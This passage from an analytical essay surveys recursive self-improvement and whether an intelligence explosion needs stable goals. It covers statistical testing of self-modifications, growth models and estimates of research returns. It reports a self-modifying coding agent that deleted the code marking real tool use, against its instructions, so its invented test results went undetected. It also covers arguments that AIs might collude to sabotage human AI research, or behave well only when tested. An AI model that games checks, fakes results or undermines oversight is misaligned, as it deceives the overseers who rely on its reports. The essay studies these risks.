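Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, deal with compounding errors by making the tests stricter over time. The designers choose a total risk δ of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. The *k*th test may then accept such a change with a probability of at most

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

These probabilities never add up to more than δ, however many tests there are. If δ is 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The system has to choose the candidate before it collects the data for the test, so it can't pick data that happen to suit the candidate.

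Strict tests need a lot of evidence. For one simple test, Wu and colleagues calculate how many paired comparisons are enough to accept a real improvement of size μ with probability 1 − β:

$$n>\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

With δ at 5%, a system needs about 2,400 comparisons in the first test, and 5,000 in the hundredth, to have a 90% chance of accepting an improvement of 10 percentage points. An improvement of one point takes 100 times as many. More efficient tests exist, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's usual 60 tasks are far too few for such a guarantee. Designers can draw the same tasks repeatedly, but the guarantee then covers only those tasks.

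In one experiment, Wu and colleagues had a system repeatedly adjust a program for numerical integration. When it accepted changes after eight quick comparisons, 76.5% of runs included at least one change that didn't help. With the stricter tests, none of the 2,000 runs included such a change. The stricter tests led to only slightly better final programs, which solved 77.7% of problems instead of 75.8%, and required about nine times as many comparisons.

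They also tried the method on a small image-recognition network, this time changing the network's weights. In each round, the system trained three copies at different learning rates and proposed the best one. The first proposal passed, and accuracy on separate images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second seemed to gain 0.43 points during development, but the gain disappeared in 25,000 new comparisons, so the system kept the previous network. This is only a modest case of self-modification, because people had chosen the short list of learning rates in advance.

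A fixed lifetime budget δ for the probability of accepting useless changes can also stop improvement. Suppose the evidence from any one test is at most *B* times as likely for a real improvement as for a useless change. A test that accepts useless changes with probability α<sub>k</sub> can accept real ones with probability at most *B*α<sub>k</sub>. The expected number of accepted changes over the system's life is therefore at most *B*δ, which is 50 if *B* is 1,000 and δ is 5%. An agent that trusts a weaker theory with each new successor runs out of improvements in a similar way. However, the tester can avoid the limit by collecting more evidence for each successive change.

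A change may also affect the situations the agent later encounters, so that earlier tests no longer represent them. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines a similar budget with a correction for such shifts, but doesn't prove that the combination is safe when the agent proposing the changes can exploit weaknesses in the tests.

### Agents that satisfy the measure

All these guarantees concern the score, and an agent can raise its score in ways its designers never wanted. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they gave the Darwin Gödel Machine a different problem. The language model sometimes wrote out a successful test run without having run any tests. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's program mark every real use of a tool. The agent lost points if the marks appeared in the model's own writing, because that meant the model was imitating a tool.

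One version of the agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by finding and removing some of the invented results. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications by deleting the code that made the marks, although its instructions said to leave them alone. The model could still invent results, but the scoring program could no longer detect them. The researchers had hidden the scoring program from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when it wasn't hidden.

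Stricter statistics would not have exposed the cheating. The agent's score really was higher, so more tests would only have increased confidence that the agent was an improvement. People found the problem by reading the code, which becomes harder as systems make more changes and the changes become more complicated.

AI examiners can themselves be biased. Iacob and colleagues found that their AI reviewers could be too lenient towards papers written by AI. They collected AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. This produced a reviewer that was equally strict with human and AI work, but it worked only because the researchers knew which bias to look for.

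None of this shows that the agents' goals changed. In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. The agent that deleted the marks did what the search rewarded, so the measure was faulty from the beginning. Self-modification made the problem worse by giving the agent access to part of the measuring system.

### Changes that damage learning

A change can also improve an agent's current score while making it less able to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives the example of a program that sorts points on a line into two classes by fitting a polynomial, and that can switch to a polynomial of higher degree. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels on 20 different points, even random ones, so a perfect fit gives no reason to expect correct answers about new points. If the program raises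 the degree whenever this improves the fit, it may never have enough data to justify its conclusions.

They measure the flexibility of a set of predictors by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the set can label in every possible way. Their main theorem is that if the set of all predictors an agent could reach by modifying itself has a finite VC dimension, enough data from any source will guarantee that the agent learns nearly as well as the best predictor in the set. No such guarantee is possible if the VC dimension is infinite.

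One proposal is to accept a change only if it reduces errors on separate data by a clear margin and keeps the new design within a limit on flexibility that the designers set in advance. With high probability, every accepted change is then a real improvement of at least some minimum size, which limits the number of changes. If the error rate starts at 30%, the best possible rate within the limit is 10%, and each change must gain at least one percentage point, the agent can make at most 20 changes.

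The theorem is less worrying than it sounds because it covers every possible source of data, including the worst cases. Large neural networks are flexible enough to memorise random labels, yet they usually generalise well from real data. An agent that exceeds the limit loses the guarantee but may still learn well.

Losing it could still matter for safety. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) points out that an agent with unlimited flexibility may no longer generalise from a finite number of corrections. It might fix each mistake people identify but make the same kind of mistake in the next new situation.

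The two tests only work if the agent can't change them, and an agent that would score better under weaker tests has a reason to weaken them. Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest making the tests unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or applying further tests to any change in them. The last option creates a regress, which they don't claim to have solved.

### Whether testing solves the stability problem

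Testing avoids the Löbian obstacle because it compares results, so nobody has to prove in advance that a successor's reasoning is sound. A fixed test also prevents the growing errors that Tětek and colleagues described, in which each agent approves a successor that is slightly worse at approving successors. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, tested its eightieth agent on the same tasks as its first.

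But this works because the agent doesn't control the test. The setup is much like the fixed program that improves another program, but with measurements instead of proofs. Premise 4 was about an agent that can rewrite any part of itself and still pursue the same goals. These experiments avoid that problem by preventing the agent from changing part of the system. Even the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which replaces its own examiners, depends on human judgements that it can't edit.

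The experiments also provide little evidence about whether goals would survive more thorough changes. A coding agent gets most of its knowledge and behavioral tendencies from its language model, and none of the systems that used a language model modified it. Each new version therefore started with the same underlying dispositions. A system that trained its own replacement would not have this protection against changes in its goals.

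Relying on a fixed test is less of a problem for improving skills than for preserving goals, because people can write harder programming problems as agents improve, and checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Nobody has a comparable test for goals. The statistical guarantees require test results to be a fair sample of an agent's behaviour, and they wouldn't be if the agent could recognise tests and behaved well only during them. So developers can already build systems that get better at measurable tasks by changing themselves, but they can't yet verify that such systems would keep the same goals if they could change every part of themselves.

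## Whether an intelligence explosion needs these problems solved

Premise 5 connects the theory of optimal agents to a forecast. If it is true, an intelligence explosion cannot happen until someone works out how a finite agent inside the world can rewrite itself and keep its goals. Soares had in mind a single agent that goes through the whole process and still has the same goals at the end. But "intelligence explosion" usually has a broader meaning, which requires only that AI systems keep producing more capable AI systems. These could be different agents with different goals.

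### Capability and goals

Good's argument doesn't depend on what goals the machines have. Suppose an AI starts a chain of 20 successors, each twice as capable as its predecessor and each with a 10% chance of having different goals than its predecessor. The last would be about a million times as capable as the first AI, and the chance that the goals had never changed would be about 12%. The outcome might conflict with the goals of the first AI and of the people who built it, but it would still be an intelligence explosion.

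The Löbian obstacle is a problem for an agent that wants proof that its successor will serve its goals. A lab that only wants a better score on a test of AI research doesn't need this proof.

*SAHOO* (2026) describes a method for monitoring systems that repeatedly improve themselves, which tracks their gains in capability separately from their drift away from the intended goals. It treats a change in vocabulary as one sign of drift, since this may go along with a change in values. That seems a weak sign, because a system could adopt new aims without changing how it writes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, points out that the theorems about preserving goals concern idealised agents. Nobody knows whether goals would last through a long series of updates to systems built on language models. If an update changes the procedure that selects successors,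 people have to recheck any guarantee about the old procedure.

Even if goals drift from one generation of AI to the next, each generation must keep working on its successor. If a new model stopped doing AI research, it would produce no successor, but its developers could discard it and train another. So even this requirement doesn't depend on a theory of stable goals.

### Growth without self-modification

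An agent can become more powerful without changing its design. The LessWrong commenter credited Hutter with the view that an optimal agent would do this by running on more and more hardware. Such an agent would have no successor to approve, so premise 4 wouldn't apply to it.

How much the agent gains depends on how well it uses the hardware. AIXItl, for example, would gain almost nothing. Hutter notes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that many practical algorithms give better answers the longer they run, but tend to level off below the best possible answer on realistic learning problems. Soares objected that an agent won't try to obtain computers unless it understands that it runs on them, but this matters less if a company buys the computers for it.

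A second route is to employ AI systems as researchers. They would design and train new models, as human researchers do, without changing their own code. In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, David Manheim observes that such models "are not actually self-improving", because they are building their own replacements. The process can still be recursive. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses the term "recursive development" for changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates, and a team of AI researchers could change all of these without editing itself. Human researchers don't know in detail how their own brains work, and can't prove that the models they train share their goals, yet the models have kept improving. An AI researcher could likewise improve models without understanding its own workings or proving that its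 successors share its goals.

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Ben Goertzel (2011) treat the copying of AIs as one of the main mechanisms of an explosion. Every human expert has to learn the subject from scratch, but if one AI becomes a world expert, its owners can copy it and get a community of experts at once. If the first such AI needs a supercomputer, there will be few copies and the explosion will start slowly. Loosemore and Goertzel expect it to speed up as hardware gets cheaper.

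"Why an Intelligence Explosion Is Probable" falls back on faster hardware if software turns out to be too complicated for an AI to improve. Neurons exchange signals about once every millisecond, and electronic circuits could easily do so a thousand times as fast. An AI that worked like a brain could therefore think a thousand times faster without changing its software. The paper counts an increase to between 100 and 1,000 times the human level as an explosion, even if it took a century. If an increase to 1,000 times came entirely from speed, an AI could start the day with high-school physics and arrive at relativity by the end of it.

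Faster thinking doesn't make experiments run faster. Loosemore and Goertzel reply that research companies complain about the cost and scarcity of good scientists, not about nature being too slow. They say it would be a strange coincidence if we had run out of scientists and reached the maximum speed of experiments at the same time. This is a good argument that more scientists would help today, but it is weaker for a thousandfold increase, which could make experiments the main constraint.

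### A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion

Hutter accepts much of this picture but questions whether it should be called an *intelligence* explosion. He calls a rapid increase in computing resources a speed explosion, and reserves "intelligence explosion" for a rapid increase in intelligence to far beyond the human level.

The argument for a speed explosion goes back to Solomonoff. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AIs running on these computers do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total never exceeds four years. This calculation assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of work. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent anything infinite, but he points out that today's computers are so far from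 the physical limits that reaching those limits would still lead to a vastly different world.

Hutter imagines a virtual society of software agents, perhaps copies of human minds at first. If its computing resources are fixed, it will still have new inventions and fashions, but he finds an intelligence explosion "implausible" even with better algorithms. If extra computing resources speed up the agents and their virtual surroundings equally, the inhabitants will notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. If the extra resources are used to add inhabitants, no individual gets smarter. The society as a whole might, just as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear sign that larger groups make more intelligent decisions.

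Speeding up the agents alone is more promising. They then have more time to think about each observation, so they should make better decisions, though there may be a limit to what anyone can learn from a small amount of information. Speeding up only their surroundings has the opposite effect, since the agents get more information for each decision and less time to think about it. Hutter also asks whether a program is more intelligent than another that gives the same answers more slowly. He doesn't think there is a clear boundary between speed and intelligence.

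Human observers might not see an intelligence explosion either. At first they could record the virtual society and replay it in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Its inhabitants would also have good reasons to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise. Hutter wonders in what sense intelligence would have exploded if the inhabitants noticed nothing unusual and the observers saw only noise.

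For a forecast, what the society can do matters more than who perceives it. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, from an outward one, which turns more and more matter into computers. People could watch an inward explosion from a safe distance. In an outward explosion, they would have to compete for resources even with machines that were merely fast. Hutter thinks people would probably only be able to flee, and eventually not even that.

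His distinction does expose a weakness in the hardware route. Humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and a dog that thought a thousand times faster would still not discover relativity. Extra speed helps a system only with problems it could eventually solve anyway. A speed explosion may be enough to produce an intelligence explosion if the first AI systems that do research can make every discovery a human researcher can, but they will get stuck sooner if they lack some ability that AI research requires.

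### Whether intelligence has an upper limit

AIXI has the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter measure, so intelligence in this sense has an upper limit. Hutter says that "at face value" this rules out an intelligence explosion, but then explains why it might not.

In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, nothing could be more intelligent than a perfect player, and perfect play is easy. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it takes far too much computation, so chess programs could keep getting closer to it without reaching it. If perfect play counts as an intelligence of 1, and a program's intelligence *I* rises steadily towards 1, there is no explosion. But if we measure intelligence by 1/(1 − *I*) instead, 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100, and the score goes to infinity as the program approaches perfection. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, but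 the example shows that a bounded score can't settle by itself whether intelligence explodes, because someone has to decide what a given difference in score means.

In a society of agents close to the upper limit of intelligence, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survives. Hutter can't rule out that humans are already close to this limit, in which case even an AI with enormous computing power would be only somewhat more intelligent than we are. He doubts it, and finds no good argument that evolution stopped near the maximum.

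Hutter thinks that competition for computing resources would produce increasingly intelligent agents, until the society consisted of agents that resembled AIXI as closely as their hardware allowed. He also expects agents below that level to improve themselves, because this increases their reward. The commenter's account of his position therefore fits an agent that is already optimal, but not the agents that would exist before it.

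An explosion could also end far below the theoretical limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) criticises the tacit assumption that an explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, which leads people to model the resulting systems as omniscient or perfectly rational. Growth might level off earlier, and at different levels in different explosions. The resulting system might therefore be far more capable than any human and still not know how to preserve its goals or build a successor it could trust.

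### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

Most writers on the subject expect an AI to improve itself if it can. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the usual reason, which is that almost any goal is easier to achieve if you are smarter. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that many AIs would have a better reason to refuse, because a more capable system with different goals would be dangerous to the AI that created it for the same reasons it is dangerous to humans.

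Salib, a law professor, develops the argument through the example of an AI that makes paper clips and is considering whether to build a better version of itself.

1. It could give the new AI a copy of its own training objective. But if the objective rewards each AI only for the clips it makes itself, the two are now rivals for the same metal, and the new one is more capable.
2. It could connect both AIs to a single shared objective. But the first AI may not care about that objective. During training it earned rewards by bending metal into clips, so it may have learned to value bending for its own sake. The new AI may discover that casting clips is faster and learn to value casting. It makes more clips, and by the first AI's standards it is a disaster.
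3. It could try to pass on the goals it actually has. But these lie scattered across billions of parameters, and it can't read them any better than human researchers can.

Something like the second step has happened in an experiment. Researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys, in an environment that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to one with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest. It had learned to value the keys, although it had been rewarded only for opening chests.

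Salib concludes that an AI would find it about as hard to align a successor with itself as people find it to align AI with them. The AI's behaviour then depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves itself until it recognises the risk, then pauses |
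| Improve, align, recognise | Improves itself without a pause |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do both |
| Align first, then the others in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can |

Salib considers the third row by far the most likely. Most people can understand why a powerful AI with different goals would be dangerous, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore expects an AI to acquire these abilities in that order, and progress to level off at roughly the human level, "at least if the AIs have any say". AIs might enforce this pause together, since they could show each other their code to prove their intentions and there might be only a few of them to persuade. Salib suggests that they might also sabotage human research into more capable AI.

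### Improvements that seem safe, and pressure to take risks

Hutter thought disinclination was more likely than anything else to prevent a singularity, but still not very likely to do so. Salib makes a serious case for it, but an AI could refuse every dangerous change and still improve a great deal.

An AI could, for example, run more copies of itself. Salib replies that if its goal is something like "maximise the metal that I bend", each copy becomes a competitor. Readers on LessWrong answered that the AI could give each copy a short task, forbid it to make further copies, and delete it when the task is done. Salib accepts that faster hardware would be relatively safe for the AI, but argues that it might have to build a chip factory, which people would notice. He also argues that a mind running at a very different speed might develop different priorities. The objection about the factory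 doesn't apply if people are already building chip factories.

Small changes to the AI itself may also be fairly safe. One reply to *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* points out that when an AI first matches the best human researchers, the best known way to make such an AI will be the method that just produced it. Variations on that method should often produce similar AIs. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* similarly argues that the first successor needs to be only slightly more capable, so the training that made the current AI trustworthy might work again. Both arguments are plausible for one step, but small errors can add up over many steps, as they did for the imperfect optimisers that Tětek and colleagues studied.

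Competition further weakens the case for an AI refusing to build a successor. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 10 units of its goal by carrying on as it is, 100 units if a successor with the same goal takes over, and nothing if the successor has a different goal. It should build a successor only if the chance that the successor shares its goal is above 10%. If there is a 90% chance that its developers will soon replace it with a model that has other goals, carrying on is worth only 1 unit, and any chance above 1% is enough. Manheim argues instead that a model gains nothing by helping to build its replacement, because companies discard each model when they have a better one. This is right if the company chooses the replacement's goals, but a model that could influence those goals would have a reason to help.

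Developers can also overrule a model's refusal by retraining it until it cooperates. Manheim concedes this, and also that AI systems may be no better than people at resisting local incentives to do something dangerous for everyone. One commenter was more hopeful, arguing that people race ahead partly because they are unsure whether the danger is real, and that more capable AIs should be less unsure. Another commenter described a tabletop exercise in which the misaligned AIs declined to start an intelligence explosion because they didn't expect to control the result. The exercise is weak evidence of what a trained model would do.

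The largest gap in Salib's argument is that it doesn't cover systems that lack goals of this kind or don't think about what will happen to them. Salib sets aside AI tools that people use to improve AI, calling them a serious danger but not self-improving in the relevant sense. Much of what has happened since Salib first posted the paper in May 2023 falls under that exclusion. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote their own code because they were instructed to as part of the search, and they didn't first have to decide that it was in their interest.

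Competition could favour such systems. An AI that accepts any capable successor can move faster than one that first checks that its successors share its goals. The systems most likely to drive an explosion may therefore be the ones that care least about preserving their goals, the opposite of what we would expect from premise 5. The premise does hold for an agent that cares about its goals, foresees the risk, can't reduce it enough by cautious steps, and has the power to refuse. The theory of stable self-modification describes roughly this kind of agent.

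### Whether AI systems would find the problems easier

A sceptic can grant all this and still say that the problems in premises 2 to 4 will slow an intelligence explosion down. People have worked on these problems for decades, and an AI about as capable as a person would presumably find them about as hard as people do.

Loosemore and Goertzel answer that an explosion has only one absolute prerequisite, an AI smart enough to understand its own design. They think human-level general intelligence nearly guarantees such understanding, because some humans will understand the design by then and the AI can do whatever they can. They say the explosion starts when such an AI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory". It may be no smarter than its colleagues, but its employers can copy it, run it faster, and connect it directly to programming and verification tools.

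Those advantages should help with problems that mainly require more work. They can't remove a mathematical limit such as Gödel's theorem, although a smarter machine may find better ways to do without the proofs that the theorem rules out. They also help less when nobody has a good test of whether a solution works. A thousand copies could try a thousand ways of preserving a model's goals and not be able to tell which had succeeded.

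Loosemore and Goertzel's prerequisite could mean that an AI must understand how it was trained, or that it must understand how its parameters produce its behavior. Engineers know how to train a large neural network but know much less about how its billions of parameters produce what it does. An AI that understood only its training could still train a more capable successor, as engineers do now, so an explosion may not require understanding the parameters. But to find out what goals the successor had, the AI would probably have to understand the successor's parameters, so understanding only the training may not be enough to preserve its goals.

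Wyeth agrees with Soares that AIXI offers no insight into self-improvement, though embedded versions of it might. But Wyeth doesn't consider safe self-modification the main obstacle to alignment. People first have to build even a modestly superhuman agent that shares human values, which currently seems out of reach. Making that agent's self-improvement safe is a further problem, which the agent could help solve. If the agent has the wrong goals, safe self-modification would only help it keep them.

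## How difficulty affects the speed of self-improvement

A better AI can do more research, but the research may also get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Progress speeds up if the first effect is stronger and slows down if the second is. We can't tell which will happen just from knowing that a problem is hard, because a hard problem may never get harder, while one that starts easy may get much harder with every step.

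### Returns and recalcitrance

Yudkowsky's return on cognitive reinvestment, the counterpart of k in Fermi's reactor, measures this balance. Fermi could hold k steady with a control rod, but an AI's return may change as the AI improves. For example, its first improvement might make many others possible, while its hundredth might make almost no others possible.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the return into two parts in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, gives Bostrom's model as

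$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{O}{R}$$

where *I* is a system's intelligence, *O* is optimisation power, meaning the effort that goes into improving the system, and *R* is recalcitrance, meaning the system's resistance to improvement. A smarter AI can contribute more of the effort, so *O* rises with *I*. If *O* rises in proportion to *I* and *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that *R* may rise as well. If it also rises in proportion to *I*, the two effects cancel out and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. An AI that went from 100 to 110 in one year would reach 121 in the next under the first assumption, but only 120 under the second.

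Such numbers mean little without a scale for intelligence, which the model doesn't include. Toby Ord gives the example of chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio between two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A chess program that gains 100 points a year therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in strength. Benthall's linear growth could likewise be exponential on another reasonable scale.

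### A model of research that speeds itself up

Economists get round part of this problem by measuring efficiency. If software does the same work with half as much computation, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so its quality *S* has doubled. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use an equation that economists developed for technical progress in general:

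$$\frac{dS}{dt}=c\,S^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

- *E* is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- λ is the return to research effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is lower if they duplicate each other's work.
- β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of *S* divides the growth rate by 2<sup>β</sup>.
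- *c* sets the overall pace. It covers everything that makes research equally hard at every level of quality.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. *E* is then proportional to *S*, and the growth rate becomes

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt}\propto S^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The growth rate rises with *S* if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, which is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of effort improves the software enough that the next doubling comes sooner, and progress accelerates. The threshold resembles the one for k, except that a reaction with k below 1 dies out, while software with *r* below 1 keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

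The table shows three cases with λ = 1, in which the first doubling always takes 12 months.

| | First four doublings (months) | Time to a 1,024-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5, *r* = 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
| β = 1, *r* = 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| β = 1.5, *r* = 0.67 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 75 years |

In the first case, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the total time never exceeds about 41 months, however many doublings there are. In the last case, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, and the total time grows without limit.

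Suppose every step is ten times harder, so that *c* is a tenth as large. In the first case, the first three doublings then take 120, 85 and 60 months, and the whole series takes about 34 years. Progress is much slower, but it still accelerates. In the last case, the first three doublings take 120, 170 and 240 months, and progress still slows down. A larger workforce has the opposite effect. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems are as good as expert researchers, OpenAI's present chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million of them, if they need as much computing power as today's systems. They allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction. At λ = 1, an error of that size would make the whole timetable ten times longer or shorter without changing *r*.

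This limits what a sceptic can infer from premises 2 to 4. If the problems are hard only in that each step takes an enormous amount of work, an explosion will come later or take longer. To conclude that it won't happen, the sceptic needs β to be greater than λ, so that difficulty rises faster than the AI's ability to deal with it. An optimist can make a similar mistake by taking rapid early progress as evidence that *r* is above 1, since the first doubling takes 12 months in all three cases.

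Ord objects that the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. Ord still considers the model useful as a rough lower bound, because AI systems could also spend some of their effort on becoming smarter.

### Benthall's argument about prediction

Benthall argues that recalcitrance must become very high for one essential skill, prediction. An AI needs to predict things in order to do nearly anything else, including working out which changes to itself would help. A Bayesian agent can become better at prediction in four ways:

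- It can apply Bayes' rule more accurately, until it does so perfectly.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start with a better prior. But the prior is by definition whatever the agent did not learn from data, so the agent has no intelligent way of improving it.
- It can get better data, which requires interacting with the world.

An AI that only rewrites its own algorithms would therefore reach a limit that it could pass only with faster hardware and better data. If these became harder to find as the AI improved, its progress would slow. Benthall doesn't consider the argument decisive, but thinks people worried about AI should pay more attention to policies on data access and storage.

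The limits on accuracy and speed mark where improvement has to stop, but like Hutter's upper bound on intelligence, they don't show how far away that point is. An exact Bayesian calculation over all programs would never finish, so every real system has plenty of room to become more accurate. Hardware limits only the number of operations per second, and a better algorithm needs fewer operations for each answer. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions has been falling by a factor of about three a year, excluding hardware improvements.

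The point about priors is correct by definition, but it rules out less self-improvement than it seems to. The closest thing to a prior in a neural network is its architecture and training method, and researchers improve these all the time by testing alternatives on data they already have. If we count this as learning from data, then an AI can learn much more from existing data by improving its own design, which the argument was supposed to rule out.

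Data may well be a serious constraint. Chan and colleagues report a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can get round this by attempting problems and learning from whether a program accepts their answers. An AI researcher can similarly change a training method and measure the result, while a biologist may have to wait weeks for an experiment. Benthall's argument therefore applies better to an AI improving at everything than to one improving only at AI research.

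### Estimates of r

The usual way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of running AI models grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, and the research staff of leading laboratories at 0.86. The ratio is 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. A factor of 2 would be enough to keep the growth rate constant.

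Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth made much of the early case for an explosion driven by software alone in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation. They put *r* between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden later gave a central estimate of 1.2. In 2024, Erdil and colleagues had found 0.83 for chess programs. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for several areas of AI, using the number of published papers to measure research effort.

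| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

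*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research institute Epoch AI, uses 1.25 for software. Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues calculated how fast progress would accelerate if the estimates from Ho and Whitfill's work held after full automation. On average, these give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster than today after about 17 months.

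A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means twice as many researchers make progress more than twice as fast. Tadepalli's model doesn't allow λ to exceed 1. If we set λ to 1 and choose β so that *r* stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. So *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but we also need λ or β to say how quickly.

All these estimates have problems with their data. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other areas, such as the residual connections in transformers, which came from computer vision. Most estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the number of AI systems that can work as researchers depends on how efficiently developers can run one. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same years, and some improvements help only at large scale, so part of what looks like better software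 may be the effect of more chips. Chan and colleagues think this makes the estimates of *r* too high for a world with a fixed number of chips. But the estimates mostly leave out progress after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

The basic model also treats ability as a matter of numbers, implying that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than one of the field's leading researchers. Tadepalli finds this implausible and therefore separates efficiency from capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks. An explosion needs returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability.

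Returns for capability are harder to measure, since nobody has a full list of the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli estimates them from how long skilled people take to do the tasks that AI can complete. By this method, each time that length doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the research work that still needed humans. The central estimate for capability is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, so efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations that used random values for the uncertain quantities. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the historical data are too noisy to estimate that probability.

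### Whether experiments need more computing power

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips, and in a software-driven explosion the number of chips is fixed. Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter with a second estimate, based mainly on OpenAI since late 2022. Computing power grew at a rate of about 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. They weight computing at two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, which puts the growth of research effort at about 1.15 and *r* at just under 1. If AI then multiplies the researchers but not the chips, only the remaining third of the inputs grows, so *r* falls to about 0.3. The same correction also brings all their other estimates below 1, including the one for language models, which falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

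The correction assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for missing chips. How well they can do so depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, firms use σ% more computing per researcher. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what an explosion requires in each case:

- If σ is above 1, researchers can replace chips well enough that the ordinary condition applies, and *r* must be above 1.
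- If σ is exactly 1, *r* must still be above 1 after a correction like the one above.
- If σ is below 1, the chips put a ceiling on research effort. An explosion then requires a negative β, so that ideas get easier to find as they accumulate. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because progress would then explode even with a fixed number of human researchers.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the firms used far more of it per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58. But the largest models also grew, so experiments at that scale became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of this size instead of raw computing power, they got a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable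 from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

These data can't settle which version is right, because there are only 27 observations, one for each firm in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for how much computing the firms used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, although the second estimate is supposed to depend on how that number changes.

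Epoch AI argued for a bottleneck by comparison with manufacturing, where one study put the elasticity between workers and equipment at 0.7. If researchers and chips start out equally important, the most that an unlimited number of researchers could speed up progress is

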